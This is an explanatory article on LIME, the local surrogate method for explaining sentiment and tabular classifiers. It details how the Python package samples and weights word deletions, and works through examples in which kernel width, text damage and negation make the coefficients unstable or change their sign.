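# LIME explanations of sentiment and tabular classifiers, and their instability near decision boundaries

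## What is LIME, and what is it meant to tell us?

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) explains a single prediction of a machine-learning classifier. It sends altered copies of the input to the classifier and fits a small linear model to the outputs, without using the classifier's internals. The user sees the linear model's weights, usually as a bar chart with a handful of words or table columns. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced the method in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). That paper had over 21,000 citations by January 2025, according to *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025), a survey of LIME and its variants.

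A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of several classes, usually by calculating a probability for each class. A sentiment classifier takes a text, such as a film review, and returns the probability that it is positive. A tabular classifier takes one row of a table. For example, a bank's model might take an applicant's income, age and existing debts and return the probability that the applicant will default. With two classes, a classifier usually predicts the one with a probability above 0.5. The inputs at which the probability is exactly 0.5 form the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. A review with a 0.52 probability of being positive is close to this boundary, so a small edit may be enough to change the prediction to negative.

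Some classifiers, such as short decision trees, need no separate explanation because anyone can follow the questions they contain. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin argue in their 2016 position paper, *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, that sentiment is too hard for models of this kind because the vocabulary is too large for a short set of rules and words interact, as in negation. They propose letting the classifier be as complex as the task requires and treating it as a black box, so that the explainer only sends it inputs and reads the predicted probabilities. One benefit is that a company can replace a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) with a neural network and keep the same kind of explanation.

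Another benefit is that the explanation need not use the classifier's own features. Many text classifiers convert words into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that mean nothing to a reader. LIME instead uses interpretable yes-or-no features. For a text, each feature is whether a particular word is present. For a table, each is typically whether a value lies in the same range as the corresponding value in the row being explained.

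Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate LIME's intended use with a doctor whose software predicts that a patient has flu. LIME lists "sneeze" and "headache" as evidence for the prediction and "no fatigue" as evidence against it. The doctor, who knows medicine but not the software, can then judge whether the prediction is based on sensible reasons. LIME aims to explain only one prediction at a time. The position paper gives the example of the sentence "This is not bad", whose positive rating may be easy to explain even when the whole sentiment model is not.

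### The objective

Formally, LIME's explanation of an input $x$ is the model $g^{*}$ that this formula picks out:

$$g^{*} = \operatorname{argmin}_{g \in G}\,\Bigl[\,\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)\,\Bigr]$$

Here $x$ is the instance, the single text or table row whose prediction needs explaining, and $f$ is the black box, so $f(x)$ is the probability of the class in question. $G$ is a family of simple models, in practice almost always linear, and $g$ is one of them. The function $\pi_x$ weights each altered copy of the instance by its closeness to $x$. $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly $g$ reproduces the outputs of $f$ under those weights, and $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty for complexity. "Argmin" means "the $g$ that makes the total smallest", and that $g$, written $g^{*}$, is the surrogate.

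For the error term Ribeiro and colleagues use a weighted sum of squares:

$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{z, z'} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Each $z$ is a perturbed sample, which is an altered copy of the instance, and $z'$ is the same sample written as a string of ones and zeros, with one digit per interpretable feature. $D$ is a distance, and $\sigma$ is the kernel width, which sets how quickly a sample's weight falls with distance. The weight is about 0.37 at distance $\sigma$ and about 0.02 at $2\sigma$.

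Suppose the black box returns 0.80 for some copy and the surrogate returns 0.70, giving a squared error of 0.01. If the copy is close and has a weight of 0.9, it adds 0.009 to the total. If it is far away and has a weight of 0.02, it adds 0.0002. The explanation is local in the sense that even large errors on distant inputs add little to the total.

For text, Ribeiro and colleagues use the penalty $\Omega$ to limit the surrogate to $K$ words, setting it to zero within that limit and infinity above it. Christoph Molnar notes in his textbook chapter *LIME* that the software minimises only the error term and leaves the choice of $K$ to the user. A low $K$ makes the explanation easier to read, while a higher one may allow a closer fit.

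Because the surrogate is linear, each interpretable feature has one coefficient. If "superb" has a coefficient of +0.2, removing it lowers the surrogate's estimate of the positive probability by 0.2, whatever the other words are. The coefficient describes the classifier only as well as the surrogate matches it, and it is not evidence of whether "superb" really marks a favourable review.

### Local fidelity

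Local fidelity is how closely LIME's simple model matches the classifier on inputs near the instance. Ribeiro and colleagues argue that an explanation must at least have local fidelity to be meaningful. They also note that a feature can matter a lot to a classifier overall but very little around one input, or the reverse.

Researchers commonly measure fidelity with $R^2$, as in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026). They query the black box and the surrogate on the same generated neighbourhood and compare the outputs. A value of 1 is a perfect match, and a negative value means the surrogate does worse than a constant guess. *ABLE* (2025), which proposes a rival way of building local models, defines fidelity as accuracy in the "immediate vicinity" of the instance. The two measures can disagree because LIME's perturbed samples may spread far from the instance, and a surrogate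 can fit those samples well overall but poorly near the instance.

Kopper observes in *LIME and Neighborhood*, a chapter of a seminar book from LMU Munich, that an extremely small kernel width shrinks the "neighbourhood" to little more than the instance itself. Many different surrogates then fit it extremely well, so a high fidelity score does not by itself show which explanation is right.

### Three kinds of instability

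Fidelity is how closely a surrogate matches the black box, while stability is how closely one explanation matches another. Researchers use the term "stability" for several different comparisons. Knab and colleagues group changes to the input, the sampling, repeated runs and even the underlying model under a single "stability issue". By the standard in *ABLE*, too, neither minor input noise nor a new sampling seed should change an explanation much. These effects have different causes, so a remedy for one may not help with another.

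Run-to-run stability is agreement between explanations of the same instance made with different random seeds. LIME draws its perturbed samples at random, so a loan officer who runs it twice on the same applicant, with the same model and settings, may find existing debt ranked first in one explanation and income in the other. In *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020), who worked with credit-risk data, call explanations stable when repeated calls under the same conditions give statistically equal results. They add that many users never notice instability because they call LIME once and accept the result.

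Input stability is agreement between explanations of nearly identical instances. It is lacking if, for example, changing "film" to "movie" in a review leaves the predicted probability the same but produces a different list of important words. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) made input stability a requirement for explanations in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*. On synthetic data with two features, they found that LIME's explanations were fairly stable for a linear classifier but varied considerably between some neighbouring points for a small neural network.

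It is less clear whether the explanation method is at fault in such a case. The classifier itself may behave differently at the second point, and then a faithful explanation has to change. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola raise this question and think the answer depends on the explanation's purpose. Someone debugging a model may want to see its quirks, while someone studying the underlying phenomenon wants the parts of the explanation that stay the same from point to point. Ribeiro and colleagues had already warned in their position paper that local explanations may be inconsistent with one another, since a flexible model can use a feature in different ways depending on the other features.

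Setting sensitivity is a change in the explanation when a setting changes and the instance does not. For example, two analysts might explain the same loan decision, one with the default kernel width and one with half of it, and disagree about whether age counted for or against the applicant. Kopper shows this effect in a random forest trained on simulated data, where the target rises and falls in waves along one feature. For one instance, a kernel width of 0.08 gives a slope of −4.5, while a width of 2 gives an average slope of +0.64, so the feature's apparent effect changes sign. Drawing more samples would not reconcile the two slopes, because LIME fits each line to a different stretch of the curve. When Kopper repeated the exercise with a linear black box, the width hardly mattered unless it was too small.

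Some studies separate these effects more carefully than others. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, distinguish between sampling variance and sensitivity to parameters such as sample size. Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, distinguish "inherent" instability, which occurs when the input and model are unchanged, from instability caused by small edits to the text. But they measure inherent instability by varying the number of perturbed samples, which mixes the effect of a new random draw with the effect of a changed setting.

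Ribeiro and colleagues argue that LIME is "fairly robust to sampling noise" because distant samples have little weight, but they report no experiment with repeated runs.

### The first tests

Checking whether an explanation is correct requires a classifier whose reasons are already known. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore trained decision trees and sparse logistic regressions, which add up one weight per word and set most of the weights to zero. They limited both kinds of classifier so that no prediction depended on more than 10 features. The data were 2,000 book reviews and 2,000 DVD reviews, with 1,600 of each used for training and 400 for testing. LIME then explained the prediction for each test review with up to 10 words, using 15,000 perturbed samples. The researchers measured recall, the share of the features the classifier used that appeared in LIME's explanation.

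LIME's average recall was above 90% for both classifiers on both sets of reviews. Another procedure, which deletes the most influential words one at a time, did badly on the decision trees, where removing a single word often doesn't change the prediction.

This is good evidence that LIME finds the right words in simple models, though recall is a lenient measure. An explanation that lists the right words with the wrong signs still scores 100%. If the key has six words, listing four irrelevant ones as well does not lower the score. LIME's settings were also tuned by cross-validation, so the score does not show how well the default settings work. The score is also an average over all test reviews, with no breakdown by predicted probability. If LIME recovered only half of the key for a borderline tenth of the reviews and 95% for the rest, the average would still be 90.5%.

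Later theory makes part of the result unsurprising. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, proved that when the black box is linear, LIME's coefficients are proportional to its gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each feature. They also showed that poor parameter choices can make LIME miss important features. The logistic regressions were close to the linear case, so the score on the trees, which were not, is more informative, though a tree that uses at most ten words is still much simpler than a neural network. *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* (2023) ran a harder test, using synthetic models of growing complexity for which the correct explanations were known. Every explainer's errors grew as the models gained features and interactions, and LIME failed to produce any explanation for a substantial portion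 of the models.

Another of the 2016 experiments is more relevant to the decision boundary. Ribeiro and colleagues marked a random quarter of the features as untrustworthy and had a simulated user judge, from the explanation alone, whether the predicted class would change without them. The simulated user answered better with LIME's explanations than with those of three rival methods, for all four black boxes in the test. The class changes only when removing the features moves a review across the boundary, but they report one average per classifier. Neither this test nor their others separate the reviews that started close to 0.5 from those that started far away.

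In the paper's best-known result, a support vector machine, a standard classifier of the period, learned to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism in 20 newsgroups, a collection of old internet discussion posts. It reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME's explanation of one prediction gave prominent weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which are leftover text from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

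The researchers then confirmed the suspicion without LIME. They collected 819 web pages for each class, and the classifier's accuracy on these fell to 57.3%, not far above chance. After they removed many of the offending features and retrained it, accuracy was lower on the newsgroup posts, at 88.6%, but higher on the web pages, at 69.0%. This is strong evidence that LIME can help find a fault that recurs across many documents. But such a fault will show up even if individual coefficients are unstable, so this is much weaker evidence that the ranking of words in one particular explanation is right.

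Ribeiro and colleagues concede two limits of the method. The first is that some interpretable features cannot express what the classifier does. Their example is an image classifier that labels sepia photographs "retro". No patch is responsible for the label, so no list of patches can explain it. A text classifier that responds to word order is similarly hard to explain, because a list of which words are present or absent does not record their order.

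The second limit is that if a black box is highly non-linear even close to the instance, there may be no faithful linear explanation. Ribeiro et al. suggest estimating the surrogate's faithfulness on the perturbed samples and showing the estimate to the user. The estimate could also guide a choice among other families of surrogate, but they left that to future work because linear explanations had done well in their experiments.

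## How does LIME fit a linear model to a review?

LIME makes altered copies of a text by deleting words from it. Suppose a sentiment classifier gives the review "The film is slow but the cast is superb." a 0.81 probability of being positive, and a user wants to know what each word contributed.

Ribeiro also released the method as a free Python package, LIME, whose source code fixes many details that the 2016 paper leaves open.

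### From one review to 5,000 texts

The package first lists the distinct words. It splits the text at every character that is not a letter, digit or underscore, and it is case-sensitive. The example has nine words but only eight features, because "is" occurs twice: "The", "film", "is", "slow", "but", "the", "cast" and "superb". Apostrophes also split words, so "don't" becomes two features, "don" and "t".

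LIME then makes each perturbed sample in two random steps. It draws a number $s$ from 1 to $d$, where $d$ is the number of distinct words and each value is equally likely. It then picks $s$ of the distinct words at random and deletes every occurrence of them. If it draws 3 and picks "is", "slow" and "cast", the classifier receives "The film but the superb." Spaces and punctuation stay in place, so even when every word is deleted, the classifier still receives a row of spaces and a full stop.

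LIME uses 5,000 samples by default, according to its documentation. The first is the original review, and the other 4,999 are shortened copies of it. LIME passes the samples as plain text to a user-supplied function that returns a probability for each class. The running time depends mostly on how fast the classifier is. Ribeiro and colleagues reported that an explanation took under three seconds on a laptop with 5,000 samples and a random forest of 1,000 trees.

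LIME's text version draws the number of deletions first, so for a review with 20 distinct words, deleting one word is exactly as likely as deleting ten or all twenty. About 250 copies of the review lack a single word, or 12 to 13 for each word, and about 250 lack every word and are therefore identical. The average copy has lost slightly more than half of the distinct words. The package's image version instead flips a coin for every patch of the picture, which with 20 patches would almost always delete between 5 and 15 of them.

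A review with eight distinct words has only 255 possible shortened copies, and 4,999 draws will almost certainly produce all of them. A review with twenty distinct words has more than a million. A default run covers less than half a percent of those, and changing the random seed changes which ones it covers.

### How much each copy counts

In the string of ones and zeros that records a copy, a one means that the word is still there, so the original review is all ones. To measure how far a copy is from the original, LIME uses the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two strings when one treats them as vectors. For a copy with $s$ of $d$ words deleted, the cosine is $\sqrt{1 - s/d}$. Mardaoui and Garreau (2021), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, used this to write the weight of a copy as a function of the share of deleted words alone:

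$$\pi = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\bigl(1-\sqrt{1-s/d}\,\bigr)^2}{2\nu^2}\right)$$

Here $\nu$ is the kernel width, which defaults to 0.25. (The code uses 25 because it multiplies every distance by 100.) Deleting half the words gives a distance of $1 - \sqrt{0.5} = 0.293$. Its square is 0.0858, and dividing by $2 \times 0.25^2 = 0.125$ gives 0.686, so the weight is $e^{-0.686}$, or about 0.50. Deleting all the words gives a distance of 1 and a weight of $e^{-8}$, or about 0.0003.

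| Words deleted, out of 20 | Weight at the default width |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.50 |
| 15 | 0.14 |
| 18 | 0.02 |
| 20 | 0.0003 |

These weights fall slowly as more words are removed. In a review of 20 distinct words, copies missing just one word account for only about 10% of the total weight, while copies missing more than a quarter of the words account for about half. The surrogate is "local" in that it largely ignores nearly empty texts, but it still describes the classifier's behaviour on heavily cut reviews.

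The package's kernel is also wider than the 2016 paper's for the same nominal width, because the paper's formula lacks the 2 in the denominator. A copy one kernel width away has a weight of 0.61 in the package and 0.37 in the paper.

The formula does not account for what the words mean. Deleting "The", "but" and "is" from the example gives a copy with a weight of 0.70. Deleting "slow", "cast" and "superb" gives the same weight, though a reader would consider that copy much further from the original.

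### The regression

LIME now has 5,000 rows, each with its ones and zeros, a probability and a weight. It fits the surrogate by weighted ridge regression, which chooses the intercept $\beta_0$ and the coefficients $\beta_1, \dots, \beta_d$ that make this total as small as possible:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{5000} \pi_i \Bigl(f(z_i) - \beta_0 - \sum_{j=1}^{d} \beta_j z'_{ij}\Bigr)^2 + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{d} \beta_j^2$$

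The first term is the weighted squared error. The second is the ridge penalty, which pulls coefficients towards zero and keeps them from becoming very large when the data barely constrain them. The package sets $\lambda$ to 1, which is a very light penalty with thousands of samples. For 20 distinct words, it shrinks coefficients by only about 0.2%. Mardaoui and Garreau leave the penalty out of their analysis because its effect is so small.

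The untouched review has the highest possible weight, 1, but it is one row among 5,000. In the 20-word case, the weights of all the rows add up to about 2,400, so the surrogate can still be wrong about the review that the user asked about. The package returns the surrogate's estimate for that review, along with a weighted $R^2$. If the black box gives 0.81 and the surrogate gives 0.66, the coefficients add up to a prediction 0.15 below the classifier's. Users can compare the two predictions without running the classifier again, since LIME has already calculated both.

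A default explanation lists at most ten words, which the package chooses before the final fit. It fits a ridge regression to all the words with a penalty of 0.01 and keeps the ten with the largest coefficients in absolute value. It then fits the regression again on those ten, with a penalty of 1. If the user asks for six words or fewer, the package instead chooses them by forward selection, which starts with no words and repeatedly adds the one that improves the fit most.

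The 2016 paper describes a different procedure, K-Lasso. The Lasso is a regression whose penalty pushes many coefficients to exactly zero. K-Lasso relaxes this penalty gradually to select $K$ words, then fits them by ordinary least squares. The package offers Lasso selection as an option, but even then the final fit is a ridge regression. The paper's recall test used K-Lasso with 15,000 samples, three times the package's default, so its scores of over 90% did not come from the procedure the package runs by default.

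Refitting on the selected words changes their coefficients. Suppose a review has 20 distinct words and the black box adds up their contributions, 0.05 for each of ten words and 0.02 for each of the other ten. A fit on all 20 words recovers these numbers, but a fit on only the top ten gives each of them about 0.062. This happens because LIME's copies tend to keep many words or lose many words together. A copy that contains a strong word is therefore likely to contain more of the weak ones, and the regression attributes some of their effect to the strong words. The order of the listed words stays the same in this example, but the size of each bar depends on how many bars the user asked for.

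Finally, a chart shows the words in order of the size of their coefficients, with one colour for each class. In his introduction to the package, Ribeiro uses the coefficients to predict what the black box will do. His example is a newsgroup post with a 0.58 probability of atheism, to which "Host" contributes 0.14 and "NNTP" 0.11. Deleting both words should lower the probability to 0.33 (the page prints 0.31, an arithmetic slip). A user can test this by querying the black box once more with the two words removed.

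### What the coefficients estimate

Since each run uses a random sample, its coefficients are estimates. Mardaoui and Garreau studied what happens to them as LIME draws more and more samples from the same review. They proved that, for any black box with a bounded output, including any that outputs a probability, the coefficients converge to a fixed vector that depends only on the black box, the review and settings such as the kernel width. The number of samples that the proof requires grows steeply with the number of distinct words in the review.

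The full expression for the vector is long, but it becomes readable for a very wide kernel, where every copy counts equally, and a review with many distinct words. The coefficient of word $j$ is then approximately

$$\beta_j \approx 3\,\Bigl(\mathbb{E}[f \mid \text{word } j \text{ kept}] - \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k \neq j}\mathbb{E}[f \mid \text{word } k \text{ kept}]\Bigr)$$

The first term is the average output of the black box over copies that still contain word $j$. The second is the typical value of that average for the other words. A word gets a positive coefficient if copies that contain it score higher, on average, than copies that contain a typical other word.

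The simplest test is a black box that outputs 1 when "superb" is present and 0 otherwise. Its average output is 1 over copies that contain "superb". The average is about 2/3 over copies that contain another word, for example "film", because a copy that has kept "film" has probably lost few words and so is likely to have kept "superb" too. The formula gives $3 \times (1 - 2/3) = 1$ for "superb". Mardaoui and Garreau show that the exact coefficients for such a model are 1 for that word and 0 for every other word. This holds at any kernel width, since the surrogate can match the black box perfectly.

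They also prove that the limiting vector is linear in the black box, so if a model's output is the sum of two smaller models' outputs, its explanation is the sum of their explanations. A random forest averages the probabilities of its trees, so LIME's explanation of the forest is the average of its explanations of the trees. Linearity also means that explaining "negative" instead of "positive" reverses the sign of every word's coefficient and adds no information, because the two probabilities always sum to 1. When Mardaoui and Garreau tested linearity on two random forests, the explanation of the forests' sum matched the sum of the two explanations, apart from sampling noise.

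Because LIME's explanations are linear in the model being explained, a larger model can be analyzed as a sum of simpler parts. One test model outputs 1 if a restaurant review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". In 100 runs at default settings on a Yelp review with 35 distinct words, LIME's results agreed with the theory. The three words had clearly positive coefficients, with the largest for "food", and the other words had coefficients near zero.

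Their other result concerns linear classifiers that read TF-IDF values, a standard way to turn a text into numbers. TF-IDF stands for "term frequency–inverse document frequency", and it gives a word a high value if the word is frequent in this text and rare in the collection as a whole. In the version that Mardaoui and Garreau analyse, the value of word $j$ is

$$\phi_j = \frac{m_j v_j}{\sqrt{\sum_k m_k^2 v_k^2}}, \qquad v_j = \log\frac{N+1}{N_j+1} + 1$$

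where $m_j$ is the number of times the word occurs in the text, $N$ is the number of texts in the collection, and $N_j$ is the number of those that contain the word. In a collection of 2,000 reviews, a word that occurs in all of them has $v = 1$, while a word that occurs in 19 of them has $v = 5.6$. One "superb" can thus count for as much as five or six occurrences of "the". The denominator scales the values so that their squares sum to 1.

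A linear classifier multiplies each TF-IDF value by a learned weight $\lambda_j$ (unrelated to the ridge penalty) and adds up the results. For this kind of model, Mardaoui and Garreau find that

$$\beta_j \approx 1.36\,\lambda_j\,\phi_j$$

If "superb" has a learned weight of 2 and a TF-IDF value of 0.3 in the review, it adds 0.6 to the classifier's score, and LIME's coefficient for it will be about 0.82. LIME ranks the words in the right order, which is what a user mostly needs.

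The extra 36% comes from the deletions. When LIME deletes other words from a text, the denominator of the TF-IDF formula shrinks and the values of the remaining words go up, so "superb" counts for more in LIME's average copy than in the full review. If no single word dominates the text, deleting only "superb" from the full review would lower the score by about 0.6, so the coefficient overstates the effect of that edit by about a third.

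Mardaoui and Garreau derived the factor for an infinitely wide kernel. They were surprised that it also fitted 100 runs at the default width on a review with 29 distinct words. The factor applies to a classifier that outputs the weighted sum itself. A logistic regression uses an S-shaped curve to turn that sum into a probability, so the factor may not hold for the probabilities that LIME usually explains.

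The theory also leaves out the selection of ten words, so it describes the coefficients before the refit. The convergence result applies beyond the paper's setting, in which the black box reads TF-IDF values. For a given review, the list of deleted words fully determines the shortened text, and the proof requires nothing more, so the result also covers transformers, the kind of neural network behind current language models. For transformers, however, the theory guarantees only that the coefficients converge. Mardaoui and Garreau show that the coefficients converge to informative values for simple trees and linear models, but they don't show this for other models.

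### When the kernel width changes the sign

Even with unlimited samples, a word's coefficient depends on the kernel width $\nu$. Mardaoui and Garreau plot the coefficient of "came" in one review as they vary $\nu$. It is negative at a width of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2, which includes the default of 0.25. A user would therefore read that "came" counted for the prediction at the default width but against it at a width of about 0.1.

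At a width of 0.1, a copy with half of its words deleted has a weight of about 0.014, compared with 0.50 at the default. With the narrow kernel, the coefficient for "came" mostly reflects the word's effect in a nearly complete review, while with the wide kernel it also reflects the effect in copies missing many words. Both coefficients can be accurate summaries of the same black box. Their disagreement resembles the one between Kopper's two slopes for one simulated instance.

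"Came" carries little sentiment of its own, and one word in one review can't show how often signs change. But the example does show that the default width can determine whether a word's effect is positive or negative. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose a width, and they write that the default "does not seem satisfactory in many respects". The developers of ELI5, a Python library with its own implementation of LIME, also warn users that changing the neighbourhood's size can produce opposite explanations.

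### Broken sentences

LIME removes words from the review, which can leave ungrammatical text such as "The film but the superb." This hardly matters for a classifier that only counts words, because it ignores grammar even in complete reviews. The main side effect is the rise in TF-IDF values. A transformer, however, reads words in order and in context, and it learned sentiment from complete sentences. Its accuracy on held-out reviews doesn't measure how it treats text with half of the words missing, yet LIME builds the explanation almost entirely from its outputs on such text.

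LIME relies on the changes in probability coming from the particular words that are missing. If they come partly from the damage to the sentence, that effect is attributed to words, because the surrogate has no feature for damage. This problem is separate from whether the classifier labels a fragment correctly, since a fragment often has no correct label.

Suppose a classifier gives a review with 20 distinct words a 0.9 probability of being positive, and this probability drops by 0.02 for every missing word, whichever word it is, because the classifier becomes less sure as the text breaks up. The number of missing words is 20 minus the number of ones in the row, so a linear surrogate can reproduce this drift exactly by adding 0.02 to every coefficient. "The" and "but" then appear as mild evidence of a positive review, and a word that really lowers the probability by 0.01 gets a coefficient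 of +0.01, which has the wrong sign. The $R^2$ does not reveal this error, because the surrogate fits the black box's outputs perfectly well. Small coefficients of the same sign on most of the function words are some reason to suspect this kind of drift.

LIME's weights partly protect the fit from broken sentences by reducing the influence of copies with many deleted words. In a 20-word review, copies missing more than half of their words hold only about 16% of the total weight. A narrower kernel would reduce their influence further, but it would also leave fewer samples with enough weight to affect the fit. Some broken sentences would still get a high weight, because deleting even one word can break a sentence.

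Another remedy is to replace a hidden word with a placeholder instead of deleting it. The package has a setting, `bow` (short for "bag of words"), which is on by default. With the setting off, LIME treats every occurrence of a word as a separate feature and replaces hidden words with the string "UNKWORDZ". The two occurrences of "is" in the example can then have different coefficients, and the remaining words keep their positions. The documentation recommends turning the setting off only for classifiers that use word order. Transformers use word order, so explaining one with the default settings goes against this advice.

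Some tools built on the package have changed this default. DIANNA's *Source code for lime_text* turns the bag-of-words setting off, and ferret, another wrapper around LIME, uses masking by default. With their default settings, these tools and the original package can therefore give different explanations for the same review and classifier.

A placeholder is not neutral either. A classifier with a fixed vocabulary ignores the unknown string "UNKWORDZ", which has the same effect as deleting the word. A transformer usually splits an unfamiliar string into shorter pieces from its vocabulary, so the placeholder adds those pieces to the sentence. The package lets the user choose another string, such as the mask symbol used in the first stage of training for some transformers. Those models have at least been trained to use the words around the symbol, though the reviews later used to train them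 on sentiment would not normally have contained it.

Running LIME twice, once deleting words and once masking them, is an easy way to test how much the choice matters for a given review. If "superb" ranks first both times, its rank probably does not depend on how the classifier handles one kind of damaged text. If the order changes, the explanation partly reflects how the classifier responds to gaps or placeholders, neither of which appears in the original review.

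## What does LIME show when a sentence contains a negation?

LIME's surrogate has no coefficients for combinations of words, so it cannot directly express an interaction, where the effect of two words together differs from the sum of their separate effects. Negation is a common example. "Bad" usually counts against a film and "not" often does too, but "not bad" is mild praise. A LIME chart can only show the phrase's effect as two separate bars, one for each word.

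### "This is not bad."

Ribeiro and colleagues published such a chart in their 2016 position paper. They used LIME to explain how two sentiment classifiers rated the sentence "This is not bad." One was a logistic regression on unigrams (single words). The other was an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a neural network that reads text in order and retains information about earlier words, so "bad" can have a different effect after "not".

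For the LSTM, LIME gave positive coefficients to both "not" and "bad". Ribeiro and colleagues explain that the two words make the LSTM's prediction positive only when they appear together, so both receive positive weight even though the surrogate does not model interactions. They present the chart as an illustration and report no further test of it.

The logistic regression cannot treat the two words as a pair. Its probability $p$ satisfies

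$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b + w_{\text{not}}\,x_{\text{not}} + w_{\text{bad}}\,x_{\text{bad}} + \dots$$

where each $x$ is 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is absent, each $w$ is a learned weight, and $b$ is a constant. Adding "bad" changes the right-hand side by $w_{\text{bad}}$, whether or not "not" is there. For "This is bad." to score lower than "This is.", that weight must be negative. For "This is not bad." to score higher than "This is not.", it must be positive. The model could still rate "This is not bad." as positive by giving "not" a large positive weight, but then "This is not good." would get the same boost.

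An engineer can fix this by adding a feature for the phrase "not bad" to the classifier. LIME's chart would still show the two words separately, because its interpretable features are single words regardless of which features the classifier uses.

### A worked example

Suppose that a classifier's probability of "positive" depends only on "not" and "bad". It is 0.5 with neither word, 0.3 with only "not", 0.1 with only "bad" and 0.8 with both. "This" and "is" have no effect. With the same ones and zeros as above, the classifier is

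$$f = 0.5 - 0.2\,\text{not} - 0.4\,\text{bad} + 0.9\,(\text{not and bad})$$

LIME's coefficients are linear in the black box, so it is possible to explain each term separately and add the results. The single-word terms simply contribute −0.2 to "not" and −0.4 to "bad". For the last term, Mardaoui and Garreau derived a formula for LIME's coefficients when the black box outputs 1 if a copy still contains every word in some set, and 0 otherwise. It starts from the quantities

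$$\alpha_p = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{s=1}^{d} \Pr(p \text{ given words all survive } s \text{ deletions}) \times \text{weight}(s)$$

Here $d = 4$, and at the default kernel width the weights for one, two, three and four deletions are 0.866, 0.503, 0.135 and 0.0003. Two given words both survive one deletion with probability 1/2 and two deletions with probability 1/6, and they cannot both survive three. So $\alpha_2 = (0.866/2 + 0.503/6)/4 = 0.129$. The other values follow in the same way, and four constants combine them:

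$$c = \alpha_0\bigl(\alpha_1 + (d-1)\,\alpha_2\bigr) - d\,\alpha_1^2, \qquad \sigma_1 = -\alpha_1$$

$$\sigma_3 = \frac{\alpha_0\alpha_2 - \alpha_1^2}{\alpha_2 - \alpha_1}, \qquad \sigma_2 = \sigma_3 + \frac{c}{\alpha_1 - \alpha_2}$$

For a pair of words, the coefficients are then

$$\beta_{\text{in pair}} = \frac{(\sigma_1+\sigma_2+\sigma_3)\,\alpha_2 + (d-2)\,\sigma_3\,\alpha_3}{c}$$

$$\beta_{\text{other}} = \frac{(\sigma_1+2\sigma_3)\,\alpha_2 + (\sigma_2+(d-3)\sigma_3)\,\alpha_3}{c}$$

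The table gives the values at the default width and with equal weights, as for a very wide kernel.

| Quantity | Default width | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| $\alpha_0$ | 0.3763 | 1 |
| $\alpha_1$ | 0.2338 | 0.3750 |
| $\alpha_2$ | 0.1293 | 0.1667 |
| $\alpha_3$ | 0.0541 | 0.0625 |
| $c$ | 0.01526 | 0.3125 |
| $\sigma_1$ | −0.2338 | −0.3750 |
| $\sigma_2$ | 0.2035 | 1.3750 |
| $\sigma_3$ | 0.0576 | −0.1250 |
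| Coefficient of a word in the pair | 0.640 | 0.417 |
| Coefficient of any other word | −0.078 | −0.083 |

The pair term in the classifier has a factor of 0.9, so at the default width LIME's coefficients approach these values as the number of samples grows:

- "not": −0.2 + 0.9 × 0.640 = +0.376
- "bad": −0.4 + 0.9 × 0.640 = +0.176
- "This" and "is": 0.9 × (−0.078) = −0.070 each

With equal weights, "not" gets −0.2 + 0.9 × 0.417 = +0.175, "bad" gets −0.4 + 0.9 × 0.417 = −0.025, and "This" and "is" get −0.075 each. "Bad" therefore opposes the positive prediction here but supports it at the other width, although the classifier and the sentence are the same.

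The sign changes because "bad" has two opposite effects in the classifier. It raises the probability by 0.5 in copies that contain "not" and lowers it by 0.4 in copies without "not". The surrogate combines both effects into one number. At the default width, copies that contain "not" have 62% of the total weight, so the positive effect dominates. With equal weights they have only 37.5%, and the negative effect slightly outweighs the positive one. In this example the sign changes at a kernel width of roughly 0.9, more than three times the default.

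"This" and "is" get non-zero coefficients even though the classifier ignores them, because LIME always deletes at least one word when it makes a copy. In a four-word sentence, a copy that keeps both "This" and "is" must therefore lose "not" or "bad", so the surrogate gives "This" and "is" small negative coefficients. If all copies had equal weight and LIME deleted zero words as often as any other number, these two coefficients would be exactly zero. The effect fades in longer texts, and Mardaoui and Garreau show that for a wide kernel the coefficients shrink in proportion to $1/d$.

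The surrogate also fits poorly, which a user can see from its estimate and its $R^2$. At the default width, the surrogate estimates 0.59 for the full sentence, while the classifier gives 0.80, and the surrogate's weighted $R^2$ is about 0.53. With equal weights, the estimate drops to 0.425, on the negative side of the decision boundary, and $R^2$ drops to about 0.17.

### What a positive coefficient means

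A reader can interpret a word's coefficient as the word's effect by itself, its effect in this sentence, or its average effect across the versions of the sentence that LIME makes by deleting words. These three effects differ in the example.

| Reading | "not" | "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Effect alone, without the other word | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Effect in this sentence, with the other word | +0.7 | +0.5 |
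| LIME's average, default width | +0.376 | +0.176 |
| LIME's average, equal weights | +0.175 | −0.025 |

LIME's coefficient matches neither of the simpler readings. A user who subtracts the default coefficient of "bad" from the original score of 0.80 will expect "This is not." to score about 0.62, but the classifier gives it 0.30. For one suspicious pair of words, a user can easily get the exact effects by querying the classifier on four texts: the original, the original without each word in turn, and the original without both. A narrower kernel would bring LIME's coefficients closer to the effects in this sentence. If the kernel were so narrow that only the original and the copies missing one word counted, an unpenalised fit would give exactly +0.7 for "not" and +0.5 for "bad".

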